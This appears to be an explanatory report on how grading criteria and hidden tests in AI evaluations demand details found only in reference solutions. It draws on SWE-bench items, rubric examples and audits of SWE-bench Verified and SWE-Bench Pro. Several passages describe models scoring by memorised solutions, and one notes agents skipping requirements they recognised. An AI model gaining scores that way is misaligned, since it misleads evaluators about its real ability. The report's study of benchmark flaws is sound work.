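# How facts found only in reference solutions contaminate the grading of AI evaluations

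## The parts of an evaluation item and who sees them

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what an AI model can do. One evaluation may hold hundreds or thousands of tasks, too many for experts to mark by hand whenever a new model comes out, so a computer program or a second AI model normally does the grading. The grader usually checks each answer against a solution that the evaluation's makers already know to be correct and a list of conditions they drew from that solution.

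Some of those conditions may concern *solution-only facts*, which are details that appear in the known solution but that the question neither states nor determines. A grader that requires such a detail will fail correct answers that differ on it and pass a model that has memorized the original solution. How these details get into the grading depends on how people build evaluations and which parts each party can read.

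### The item

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a test item as an individual question or problem. To study grading, it makes sense to include a reference solution and the means of grading in the item as well. The *question* is everything the model receives, including any files or code. The *reference solution* is the answer that the item's makers consider correct, usually an original piece of work such as a bug fix, a research paper or a worked proof. A *criterion* is one condition that an answer must meet to earn credit, and the *grader* is the person or program that applies the criteria.

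Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a reference solution for every task. If a known working answer passes all the graders, the task must be solvable and the graders must be set up properly. This check is useful, but it tests only one correct answer, so the graders may still reject others.

The question in this invented item is "Design a study, with at most 200 participants, of whether an exercise programme lowers office workers' blood pressure." The reference solution is a published trial, and the item's makers have written a ten-point list of criteria from it. The table shows the scores for two answers. One is a sound plan that measures blood pressure at 8 weeks and uses no wristbands. The other is a plan that a model reproduces from its memory of the trial.

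| Criterion | Points | Sound 8-week plan | Remembered trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a control group | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Enrols at most 200 people | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Randomises whole departments | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Measures at 12 weeks | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses a step-counting wristband | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plans for dropout | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 10 |

The sound plan can score at most 7, and it scores 5 if it randomises individual workers instead of whole departments. That deduction is easier to defend than the one for the wristband, because colleagues in one office may well copy each other's exercise habits. The remembered plan gets full marks even if the model that produced it designed nothing.

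### Who reads what

In the exercise item, the model reads one sentence. The grader reads the model's plan, the criteria, and perhaps the trial report. The person who wrote the item has read every part of the item.

Code evaluations have the same arrangement. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used one built from the public records of open-source software. In these records, someone reports a bug in a post called an issue. A contributor then submits a code change to repair it, called a pull request, often with new tests that confirm the repair. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) lists who gets what in a 500-item version that human reviewers screened. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair. The makers hold back the original repair (the *gold patch*), the tests that came with it, and a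 list of the tests that should go from failing to passing.

Some secrecy is unavoidable. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, written for the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that anyone can get a model to 100% by putting the answer in the prompt. But hiding test inputs is different from hiding a requirement. *Relic* (2026) gives the example of a specification that asks for software to handle two file formats, JSON and CSV. Testing the software on a JSON file the model has never seen is fair, but testing it on a third format, YAML, would add a requirement that isn't in the specification.

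An item writer who has just read the exercise trial knows that it ran for 12 weeks, and needs some effort to see 12 weeks as a design choice rather than part of the right answer.

### Ways of grading

In *exact match*, the simplest method, the grader compares the final answer with a stored one. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a tolerant version for its olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, each of which ends in a number, an expression or a short phrase. Because the same expression can be written in many ways, a language model decides whether the two answers are equivalent. The question must also supply every variable and unit that the answer needs, which leaves little room for a fact found only in the reference solution. Exact match only works for questions with a single answer, so it can't be used to grade study designs.

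*Evaluation tests* are programs, hidden from the model, that run its code and determine whether it passes. SWE-bench uses two groups. Tests in one group failed before the original repair and passed after it, so they should show whether the bug is gone. Tests in the other group passed both before and after the repair, so they should show whether the model's code broke anything else. An answer must pass every test in both groups. In principle, this leaves the model free to repair the bug in its own way, which Jimenez and colleagues counted among the benchmark's strengths. But a test can check anything the code does, including details the question didn't specify. Anthropic cite an audit of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which found that a task could require a script without specifying where to put it, while the tests checked one particular location.

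A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, often with points, and it suits answers that no program can run. Many rubrics add the points up, as the exercise item does. The research problems in *FrontierScience* work this way. Each is worth ten points, and an answer needs seven to count as a success. By that standard the sound 8-week plan narrowly passes, and the same plan with individual randomisation fails. Other rubrics are ladders. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe a scale from 0 to 10 for laboratory plans, on which each level includes all the requirements of the levels below. The grader moves up the levels and stops at the first requirement the plan doesn't meet. Because the levels are cumulative, if the wristband were required at level 2, the sound exercise plan would score 1 however good the rest of it was. *Long-Form Tasks* also reports a separate partial-credit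 score, because plans of very different quality can stop at the same level.

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that grades answers, with or without a rubric or reference solution. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* found that in several cases a model with a single rubric did at least as well as non-expert human graders, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. Evaluations differ in what they show the judge. For the research problems in *FrontierScience*, it gets the answer and the rubric. The British institute's template adds the question. Judges for mathematical proofs often get the reference solution too, which can make their grading more accurate. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared marks given by OpenAI's o3 model, on a scale from 0 to 7, with those of experts. With no supporting material,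 o3 was off by 1.68 points on average. The error fell to 1.33 with the reference solution alone, 1.07 with a marking scheme alone, and 0.96 with both.

So a judge grades better with the reference in view, at least in mathematics, but the instructions that come with the reference also matter. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's template tells the judge to treat the marking guidance as exhaustive and not to use outside information to mark an answer correct, though it may accept synonyms. Under those instructions, the judge must withhold the two points for "12 weeks" from an answer without that figure, even if it can tell that 8 weeks would do. By contrast, a prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes the reference as "not necessarily the only valid solution" and the marking scheme as advisory.

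### Making items out of finished work

Writing good items from scratch is slow. For *FrontierScience*, 42 former olympiad medallists and coaches and 45 scientists wrote a little over 700 problems, and each research problem went through at least two independent reviews. The common alternative is to start from finished work. The problem it addressed becomes the question, and its solution becomes the reference and the source of the criteria.

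Building coding items takes hardly any human labour. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They then ran the tests before and after each repair and kept the 2,294 items in which at least one test went from failing to passing. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the remaining steps. They began with about 33 million pull requests, had a language model separate the repair from its tests and an AI agent build the working environment, and ended with 807,693 items, which they used to train coding models. For 90,571 of these there was no issue, so the question was the pull request's own title and description, written by someone who already had the repair.

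Research papers go through a similar process. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, found it hard to collect new research-planning tasks from experts at scale, so they gave a language model whole papers and had it write a research goal, a rubric and a reference solution for each. A second model picked the best candidate and cut the rubric from 15 criteria to 10. Part of their collection comes from medical papers, so the exercise item is similar to real ones. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides each paper more strictly, taking the question only from its goal and background and the reference answer only from its method and experimental design.

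Exams come with solutions. Ma and colleagues took 145 mathematics competition problems and had a language model use each problem and its known solutions to write a seven-point marking scheme. One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number. Its scheme follows the steps of the reference proof in order, giving one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a counting argument, two for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and two for showing why that proves the result. For the last step, the scheme accepts either of two arguments, both of which appear in the reference solution. Ma and colleagues told their human graders to treat the scheme as a guide to the expected route, so that a valid proof by another route could still earn its marks.

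Such items are realistic as well as cheap. Real users ran into these bugs, and the software's maintainers accepted the repairs. The researchers who ran a published trial had to deal with budgets and dropouts. It would be hard to invent 2,000 problems with as much real-world detail.

The weakness comes from splitting the original work into a question and an answer, though nobody wrote it that way. Between the report of a problem and its finished solution, people made decisions, some forced and some arbitrary, and the split puts nearly all of them on the grader's side. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a clear case. A user of the scikit-learn library reported that a function ignored its *copy* setting and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and they settled the wording of a warning message in the discussion of the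 pull request. The hidden test requires that warning word for word, but the model is given only the user's report and not the discussion.

The usual quality check does not catch this, because it confirms only that the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the original repair. The scikit-learn test passes that check. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) observe in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that most such tests exist to confirm that one fix works, not to accept every fix that works. People who build these collections know that the task descriptions and tests often match poorly, and Chen and colleagues concede this about some of their own tests. The KwaiKAT Team reports in its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) that raw issue text is so often vague, or inconsistent with the final change, that the team writes new questions from the repair and its tests. Goel and colleagues instruct the model that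 writes their rubrics to leave out trivial details and outcome numbers that no one could predict. In the exercise item, that instruction might well remove the wristband, but it would probably leave the 12 weeks, which reads like an ordinary part of a trial's design.

### Contamination

*Contamination* means that an item's question or solution is in a model's training data. NAAIMES warn that a model trained on an evaluation's contents, or even on its format, may score higher than it would on unseen material, and suggest keeping questions or answers private. The American standards agency NIST keeps the test data from model developers in a testing programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

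Items made from finished work have a disadvantage because the work is usually public before the item exists. Brand and Denain think it safe to assume that all current and future models have trained on the software projects in SWE-bench Verified, including the later changes and the issues themselves. Half of those issues date from 2020 or earlier. Jimenez and colleagues had suggested avoiding this problem by continuing to collect issues newer than a model's training data, but the set of items stayed fixed. Goel and colleagues did use newer material for one of their test sets, which they drew from preprints posted after the models they studied were released. They accept that some contamination is possible for their medical papers, which go back to March 2023.

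Contamination depends on what a model has read. A solution-only fact is a defect in the item, and it makes correct answers lose marks even if no model has seen the solution. The exercise item can have both problems because the trial is a published paper. A model that trained on the paper may recall the 12 weeks and the wristbands, while other models can only guess them.

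## What makes a fact solution-only

A detail isn't solution-only just because the question doesn't mention it, since many fair criteria require something the question leaves out. For example, a mathematics problem doesn't contain its own answer, and a trial designer knows to include a control group without being told.

Aggarwal and Hu propose a better test for code. They ask whether the hidden tests would accept every correct repair that competent developers might write if they knew the project and had read the task, but had seen neither those tests nor the original repair. The same approach works for any item. Suppose competent people answer the question without seeing the criteria or the reference solution. If some of their correct answers would fail a criterion because it demands a detail they were free to choose differently, that detail is a solution-only fact and the criterion is *overspecified*.

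"Correct" has to mean that the answer does what the question asks. If it meant "meets the criteria", no criterion could be overspecified. Aggarwal and Hu also exclude contrived repairs, repairs that ignore part of the task, and repairs that handle only the exact example in a bug report and leave the same bug in place for similar inputs. Without these exclusions, a determined critic could take almost any test and find a strange answer that fails it.

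### Four kinds of detail

Aggarwal and Hu have their judges list everything the tests require and mark each requirement as specified, as settled by convention or existing code, or as open. Separating convention from existing code gives four kinds of detail, and is useful because a solver already knows the conventions of the field but has to look at the code.

A *stated* detail is in the question. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a method of auditing coding benchmarks, counts a detail as stated only if the auditor can quote the clause that states it. A detail is *settled by convention* if competent people in the field would include it without instructions. It is *discoverable* if the solver can find it or work it out with the materials and tools available, for example by reading code or doing a calculation. Finding a copy of the reference solution doesn't count, because otherwise a model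 with web access could "discover" everything in the exercise trial. Only *open* details are solution-only facts. A detail is open if several choices would do and nothing the solver can consult favours the one in the reference solution.

The exercise item has criteria of three of these kinds.

| Criterion | Points | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a control group | 2 | Convention | Without one, nobody can separate the programme's effect from other changes |
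| Enrols at most 200 people | 1 | Stated | The question sets the limit |
| Randomises whole departments | 2 | Open | Randomising individuals can also be sound |
| Measures at 12 weeks | 2 | Open | 8 weeks would also do |
| Uses a step-counting wristband | 1 | Open | A study of blood pressure can do without one |
| Plans for dropout | 2 | Convention | Some participants leave almost any trial |

Half of the ten points depend on solution-only facts. None of the listed criteria is discoverable, but the list could fairly include one that is. For example, a criterion could require the smallest fall in blood pressure that a study of 200 people could reliably detect, which a designer can calculate from published figures on how much blood pressure varies.

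The criterion about departments is the hardest to classify, because a competent designer could foresee that colleagues might copy each other. But randomising whole departments weakens a small study, because people in one department tend to be alike and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. Another designer might recruit from many offices, so that few participants know each other. The criterion would be discoverable if it gave its two points for dealing with the risk of copying, but it gives them only for the trial's own method.

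### Hard cases

Django is a Python framework for building websites. One of its form fields, SelectDateWidget, lets a visitor choose a year, month and day from three menus. In *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, Slak reported that a visitor could crash the server by putting an enormous year in the web address, and traced the crash to the line that turns the three numbers into a date. This report became the question in django-16667, an item in SWE-bench Verified. Slak explains the fault well but doesn't mention what value the field should return once the crash is fixed, and the hidden test requires exactly "0-0-0".

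In Django 2.2, released before the repair, the field already handles impossible dates such as 31 February. It catches the error and returns the submitted numbers joined by hyphens, with a zero only for a part that the visitor left blank. The shortest repair would catch the new error in the same place. For Slak's example, it would return "1234567821345678-1-1", which stops the crash and follows the existing pattern but fails the test. The existing code therefore doesn't lead a developer to "0-0-0", and in this case reading it carefully makes the test harder to pass.

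Numbers need more care, because many are missing from the question only so that the solver can calculate them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write rubrics from reference answers and used the rubrics to train other models. One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit (a measure of excess acid) of 40. The rubric contains two amounts that the question doesn't. One is 780 milliequivalents, which is 40 × 65 × 0.3, calculated with a formula that the reference answer describes as typical. A doctor who knows the formula can derive this amount.

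The second amount is about 150 milliequivalents, the dose that the reference answer recommends because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A doctor could work out that the first dose should be well below 780. But the reference answer has no calculation leading from 780 to 150, and a doctor who decided to start with a third of the full amount would give 260. Unless clinical guidelines recommend about 150, this is a solution-only fact. The rubric gives it five points, the maximum weight.

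Gunjal and colleagues also gave their rubric writer some example criteria. One requires the answer to identify a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive way to detect stones in the ureter, the tube between the kidney and the bladder. If the question asks which scan is most sensitive, naming the scan in the question would give the answer away. The criterion is fair because the item tests whether the answerer knows the name, as competent doctors do. If the question asked only for a reasonable first scan, some doctors would choose ultrasound, which uses no radiation, and their correct answer would fail the same criterion. Whether a fact is solution-only therefore depends on what the question asks.

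A result that people learned by running an experiment is usually open. Suppose the exercise trial found that blood pressure fell by 6 mmHg, and a criterion required the study plan to predict that figure. A good designer might predict a fall, and perhaps a plausible range, but couldn't know that it would be 6. If the item supplied the trial's data and software to analyse it, the figure would be discoverable. If the question asked how far blood pressure fell, the criterion wouldn't be overspecified, because every correct answer would say 6. A solver without the data would still have to predict or remember the result.

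### Details that most solvers get right by habit

Sometimes a criterion demands a choice that nearly everyone makes, although other choices would also be correct. Aggarwal and Hu tell their judges to still count such a criterion as overspecified if the judges can describe a reasonable repair that fails it. When checking their method, they found four tasks whose tests required specific choices that the task left open, such as the order of a list or the shape of an array. Earlier reviewers had cleared these tasks, and nearly all the top coding systems passed them.

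These criteria were mostly harmless for the systems tested, but a new model could lose points on one just because it has a different habit. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how often language models satisfy unstated requirements. In 41.1% of cases, a model met the requirement more than 98% of the time. But models guessed different requirements under different prompts, and when developers updated a model, its performance on unstated requirements was almost twice as likely to get worse as its performance on stated ones.

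Counting what solvers do is also unreliable in the other direction, because a detail that every model misses could still be one that a careful person would have found. *TestJack* points out that a coding agent may recognise an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, because tests during its training gave no credit for such work or it was instructed to make minimal changes. Several models may also misread a task in the same way.

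### Other faults that look similar

The answer to the question about imagined solvers is also "no" when the reference answer is wrong. If the bicarbonate reference had contained a multiplication error and given 870, doctors who calculated correctly would fail, and the reference would need correcting. A 12-week trial, by contrast, is an acceptable answer, and the mistake is rejecting any other length.

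The exercise question is ambiguous because "office workers" could mean healthy staff or staff who already have high blood pressure. A grader who accepts plans for either group does no harm, but one who insists on the group in the published trial makes that group a solution-only fact. A clear question can also have solution-only facts. Wristbands are one, though nobody who reads the exercise question is confused about them. When OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench in 2024, it listed overly specific tests and underspecified issue descriptions as separate problems.

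The two problems overlap in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer instructions. The audit classifies a prompt as underspecified if it omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer. Those requirements are solution-only facts under this report's definition, as are the implementation details that the audit puts under "overly strict tests".

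A question can also give away its answer, which lets bad answers pass. For example, if the exercise rubric had a point for "addresses blood pressure in office workers", a plan could earn it by repeating the question. Solution-only facts instead make good answers fail.

Contamination can affect an item even when all its criteria are fair. For example, a model may have memorised the answer to a flawless arithmetic problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports contamination and tests that reject correct solutions as separate problems.

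### Unstated requirements in real work

A serious objection is that evaluations would stop measuring a skill employers care about if they stated every requirement. People leave most of what they want unsaid, and an assistant who needs everything spelled out isn't much help. *TestJack* compares people who write coding tasks to customers, who never mention the features they take for granted. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research reports, includes a category of criteria for points that a well-informed person would expect even though nobody asked for them.

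Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* starts from this objection. The company argues that people now treat coding agents as senior engineers and should test them that way, with realistic instructions instead of long specifications. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. One sample instruction is 549 characters long and reads like a message to a colleague: a backlog in the production database keeps growing until someone restarts the system, so find out why and fix it. For contrast, Snorkel AI prints a 5,888-character instruction for a different task, from SWE-Bench Pro, that includes about 32 names from the code. Even the short message ends with an explicit rule about when the system may confirm that it has saved data, evidently so that the agent wouldn't have to infer it.

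Short instructions leave many choices to the solver, so a fixed set of tests would reject a lot of good work. For tasks that add a feature, Snorkel AI has an AI agent write tests to suit each submission, following a human expert's recipe. Snorkel checks the agent by running it three times on the reference solution, which must pass every time, and three times on an empty submission. Like any check against a reference solution, this tests the agent on only one correct answer.

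On this benchmark, Anthropic's top-ranked Opus 5.5 passed the tests for correct behaviour in 61.8% of its runs, but passed both those tests and the quality checks in only 39.3%. Some of the quality checks have two language models compare the submission with an expert's reference solution. Part of the gap may come from code that ignores practices plainly visible in the project, which is fair to penalise. But a judge that sees the expert's solution may also mark down a sound approach because it's different. Snorkel AI set the pass mark low, at anything above 2 out of 5, and checked it against human reviewers. That should reduce unfair marking, but the two scores alone don't show how much remains.

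Another way to test whether models attend to a project's demands is to state those demands. For *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 303 repair tasks around requirements that maintainers had raised when reviewing other people's code. They gave four models each requirement in plain words, then tested separately whether the repair worked and whether it met the requirement. Of 644 repairs that worked, 221 broke the requirement. Because the models were told the requirement, a hidden detail can't explain these failures, provided that the tests match the wording. He, Wang and colleagues screened out tasks whose tests enforced anything beyond the stated requirement.

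They also ran the same tasks and tests with the requirements withheld. Of the working repairs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 54.6% met a requirement the model hadn't seen, compared with 70.5% when it had seen it. The first figure supports the objection because it suggests that many of these requirements were discoverable, or at least matched the model's habits. The difference suggests that in other cases the model could do what the maintainers wanted but didn't know they wanted it. If the requirements were hidden, those failures would look like a lack of skill. The other three models improved by 10 to 26 percentage points when they saw the requirements. Each model tried each task only once per condition, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain.

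These requirements come from comments asking contributors to change their code, which means that human programmers had often missed them too. In one case, a contributor to the Pydantic data library added a feature that changed a public interface. A reviewer pointed out that this would break other people's programs and recommended a new parameter called *extras_ser_exclude_if*, and the contributor rewrote the code. At work, a programmer who misses an unstated requirement often gets a comment and writes a second draft. A model facing hidden tests usually gets no comment and has nobody to ask, so the evaluation leaves out much of how people deal with unstated requirements.

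### Where discoverable ends

The Pydantic comment contains two kinds of detail. A contributor could infer that the public interface should keep working, because programmers conventionally avoid breaking one and the interface can be found in the code. But the name *extras_ser_exclude_if* is arbitrary, and a contributor could read the whole project without arriving at it. The compatibility test that He and colleagues describe for this case doesn't depend on the name, because it checks whether programs written for the old interface still work. In another of their tasks, an error message must name the unsupported data type, and the test accepts any wording that includes that name.

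A codebase may follow a convention in some places and not in others. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that guesses a project's conventions from examples and then looks for counterexamples. In Jinja, a library for filling in text templates, the *first* and *random* filters each pick one element from a list and return a special "undefined" value if the list is empty. Some other filters that take lists don't do this. Someone adding a filter that picks the last element would have good reason to follow *first* and *random*, so a test could fairly require the undefined value. The same requirement for a filter that sorts the list would need some other support.

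Given these cases, it is reasonable to expect anyone who calls a detail discoverable to show where a solver would find it, and the evidence there should favour the required choice over the alternatives. "0-0-0" fails the second requirement. Applying this standard requires access to whatever the solver had. OpenAI let the AI agents in its SWE-Bench Pro audit search each project's code, so that they could recognise when nearby code would fill a gap in the instructions. Aggarwal and Hu showed their judges only the task and the tests, and acknowledge that a convention in the code might settle a detail the judges considered open.

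Access doesn't remove all doubt because, as *TestJack* notes, nobody can directly observe what a reader can infer. Experts will disagree about some details, probably including the randomisation of departments. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research assistants, has a cautious rule for some of these cases. Its experts label each criterion as explicit or "implicit but reasonable", and a criterion tied to a specific example stays optional unless the question requires that example. Under that rule, a rubric could require some way of checking that the office workers exercised, with a wristband as one optional method.

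## How solution details enter hidden tests

The test that comes with a bug fix may call functions the programmer has just written and check for results the programmer chose. This does no harm within the project, because the test and the fix are added together and match. It causes problems when someone uses the test to grade another solver's fix for the same bug.

### From pull request to item

Jimenez and colleagues used a program to turn tests into graders for SWE-bench. The program selected pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed tests. To find the ones that resolved an issue, it searched each pull request's title, description and commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to their saved changes) for phrases such as "fixes #24", which link the pull request to issue number 24. It identified changes to tests by words like "test" in a file's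 path. This left 11,407 candidates.

For each pull request, the program then used the title and description of the linked issue as the question, which averages 195 words. It put comments from before the contributor's first commit in a separate hints field, which Jimenez and colleagues didn't use in their experiments. They excluded later comments so that details of the solution wouldn't leak to the model. The cut-off makes sense, but it also removes any later discussion in which the maintainers decided what the repair should do, as they did with the wording of scikit-learn's warning.

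The program divided the code changes by file path. Changes to test files became the evaluation tests, and all other changes became the gold patch, which edits about 33 lines in three functions on average. Running the tests with and without the gold patch then reduced the candidates to the final 2,294 items. None of these steps involved comparing the tests' requirements with those stated in the issue.

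Hidden tests often check only what the problem description covers. OpenAI give an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function *kernS* crashed on the input "(2\*x)/(x-1)", and the hidden test checks that *kernS* returns the right expression for that input. A solver can pass with any working fix.

The average item has about nine tests that must go from failing to passing, and the median item has another 51 that check existing behaviour. Because an answer must pass them all, one unfair test is enough to fail a correct repair.

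Jimenez and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They point out that programmers name new functions more or less arbitrarily, so if a test calls a new function by name, even a human developer may find the item impossible. To exclude such items, they dropped any whose test log without the gold patch contained an ImportError or an AttributeError, which Python typically raises when code refers to a name that doesn't exist. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a tool for building similar benchmarks, uses the term "error2pass" for items whose tests can't run before the repair. A case study in that paper found that including them can make models look less capable than they are.

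This filter excludes much of the work of adding features, because a new feature often needs a new function, and the project's own tests will naturally call it. A benchmark that keeps such items has to tell the solver the function names or test the feature some other way.

### A function name the issue never mentions

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. In the issue behind the item pylint-4551, a user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which Python programmers can add to show what kind of value a variable should hold. The user gave a short example with the hint "a: str = None" and asked for "something like" *a : String* in the diagram.

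A solver could do this in several ways. Pyreverse has to work out what to print beside each variable, so the solver could add a few lines at that point to read the hint. Or they could write a separate function, give it any sensible name and put it in any suitable file. The original contributor wrote a function called *get_annotation* in *utils.py*. One of the hidden test files begins by importing *get_annotation* from that file.

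If *get_annotation* doesn't exist, Python stops at the import and runs none of the tests in the file. A solver whose diagrams are correct therefore gets the same result from that file as one who changed nothing. The error log contains only the import error, with no information about the diagrams.

OpenAI accept that some models might think of creating such a function, but point out that a correct repair doesn't need one with this name. The same test line imports *get_visibility*, an existing function in *utils.py*, and a solver who found it there might start a new function's name with "get". But *get_type_hint* would fit that pattern equally well, and the pattern gives no reason to write a separate function. Aggarwal and Hu classify tests that depend on a new, unmentioned name as "significantly overspecified".

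The filter for new names should have removed this item. *get_annotation* doesn't exist in the unrepaired code either, so running the tests there should have produced the same ImportError. The item still entered SWE-bench and later SWE-bench Verified.

### Two issues missing from the question

The item sympy-18199 concerns the SymPy function *nthroot_mod*, which solves equations in modular arithmetic. Given *a*, *n* and *p*, the function looks for values of *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user noticed that it misses the solution *x* = 0 whenever *p* divides *a* exactly. In the user's example, *a* is 289 (17 × 17), *n* is 5 and *p* is 17. Both 289 and 0⁵ leave no remainder when divided by 17, so *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function didn't return it.

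A solver can fix this by checking whether *p* divides *a* and, if so, including 0 in the answer. The original pull request did much more. Its description lists three issues as fixed and adds that the function "now supports composite moduli", meaning that *p* no longer has to be prime. Composite moduli require a different method. For example, to find the values of *x* for which *x*² leaves the same remainder as 4 when divided by 15, one can solve the problem separately for 3 and 5 and then combine the results, which gives 2, 7, 8 and 13.

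The question describes only the missing zero. It uses "mod p", and mathematicians usually reserve the letter *p* for primes, so a solver has no reason to think about composite numbers. But the hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often correctly fixed the issue in the question but failed the tests for the other two.

In this case too, the published item doesn't match the published method. Jimenez and colleagues explain that when a pull request resolves several issues, their program joins the text of all of them to make the question. This pull request's description has "Fixes" before all three issue numbers, the kind of phrase the program searches for.

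Even if the filter for new names worked perfectly, it would catch few of the details that can enter a test. The table applies it to these two items, to the scikit-learn and Django items from earlier sections, and to django-14725, whose tests use a new parameter, *edit_only*, that OpenAI says the question doesn't explicitly require.

| Item | What the tests demand | Would the filter for new names catch it? |
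|---|---|---|
| pylint-4551 | A function called *get_annotation* | It should have |
| django-14725 | A parameter called *edit_only* | No, because an unknown parameter raises a different error |
| scikit-learn-14520 | A warning in exact words | No, because no name is missing |
| django-16667 | The value "0-0-0" | No, because no name is missing |
| sympy-18199 | Support for composite moduli | No, because the function already exists |

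Even when a question asks for a message, the test can require more than the question specifies. *Relic* gives the example of a specification that requires an error log, which doesn't justify accepting only one unpublished wording.

### What human reviewers missed in SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review the questions and tests of 1,699 SWE-bench items. Three developers independently rated each item from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the question was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed an item if any developer gave it a rating of 2 or more. By this rule, 38.3% of the items had an underspecified question and 61.1% had tests that might be unfair. Because of these and other problems, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the items, then selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the roughly 540 left.

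OpenAI expected this rule to remove too many items. But pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 both survived, so none of the three developers who read each one can have rated its fault as serious. The developers had time to get to know each project but weren't necessarily experts in it. It may also be hard to notice that a name is arbitrary while looking at the code that uses it.

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 items that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team checked every problem they reported.

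The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%). In 49 items (35.5%), the tests required particular implementation details, as in pylint-4551. OpenAI called these tests *narrow*. In 26 items (18.8%), the tests were *wide*, meaning they checked for features the question didn't mention, as in sympy-18199. The other seven (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults. Only the narrow and wide tests involve solution-only facts, and together they account for 54.3% of the sample.

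The 59.4% and 54.3% rates apply only to the audited sample, which OpenAI chose for its difficulty. Models usually fail tests that require a name nobody can guess, so a sample of items that a model fails will contain a higher proportion of unfair tests than the whole benchmark. If the 362 items outside the sample were all sound, the 82 faulty items would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true rate is probably higher, because o3 could have passed an unfair test consistently by habit or from memory. How much higher is unknown, since the audit didn't include the other 362 items.

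Even 16.4% is a lot, because a model that solved every item except those 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Models do pass some of the faulty items. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, which it sees as a sign that the model had trained on the solutions. A model could therefore score above 83.6%, but part of its score would come from passing tests that a correct repair could easily fail.

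OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro also generated its items programmatically from the history of real projects. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too.

This time the audit started with an automated filter rather than a sample of hard items. The filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts across the dataset and flagged 286 items as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each item several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each item from the question, the tests and the gold patch before looking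 at the filter's analysis.

The agent-assisted review found that 200 of the benchmark's 731 items (27.4%) were broken, and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Because these percentages are shares of all the items, they can serve as estimates for the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified. They leave out any broken items that the filter missed. OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30%.

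Some of these faults don't involve solution-only facts. The audit has four categories. *Overly strict tests* is a new name for narrow tests, and *underspecified prompts* is a new name for wide ones. The second change moves the blame from the tests to the question, which is reasonable because adding the missing requirements to the question would also solve the problem. The third category is *misleading prompts*, which direct the solver towards something the tests reject. The fourth is *low-coverage tests*, which check too little and let incomplete work pass, raising scores instead of lowering them.

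The engineers considered low coverage the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. Without those items, the two totals fall to 24.7% and 23.3%, so the reviews were much closer on how often good answers fail than on their overall totals. They agreed less on individual items, where the engineers' and agents' categories overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in one item.

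In one item in the audit, the question is detailed but still omits what the hidden tests require. The task is to turn entries in a table of contents into text, and the instructions specify the format down to individual spaces. Their examples show a line starting with one space before the first vertical bar, but the tests require two. A solver who follows the instructions exactly will fail, and can pass only by ignoring the examples and using the original spacing.

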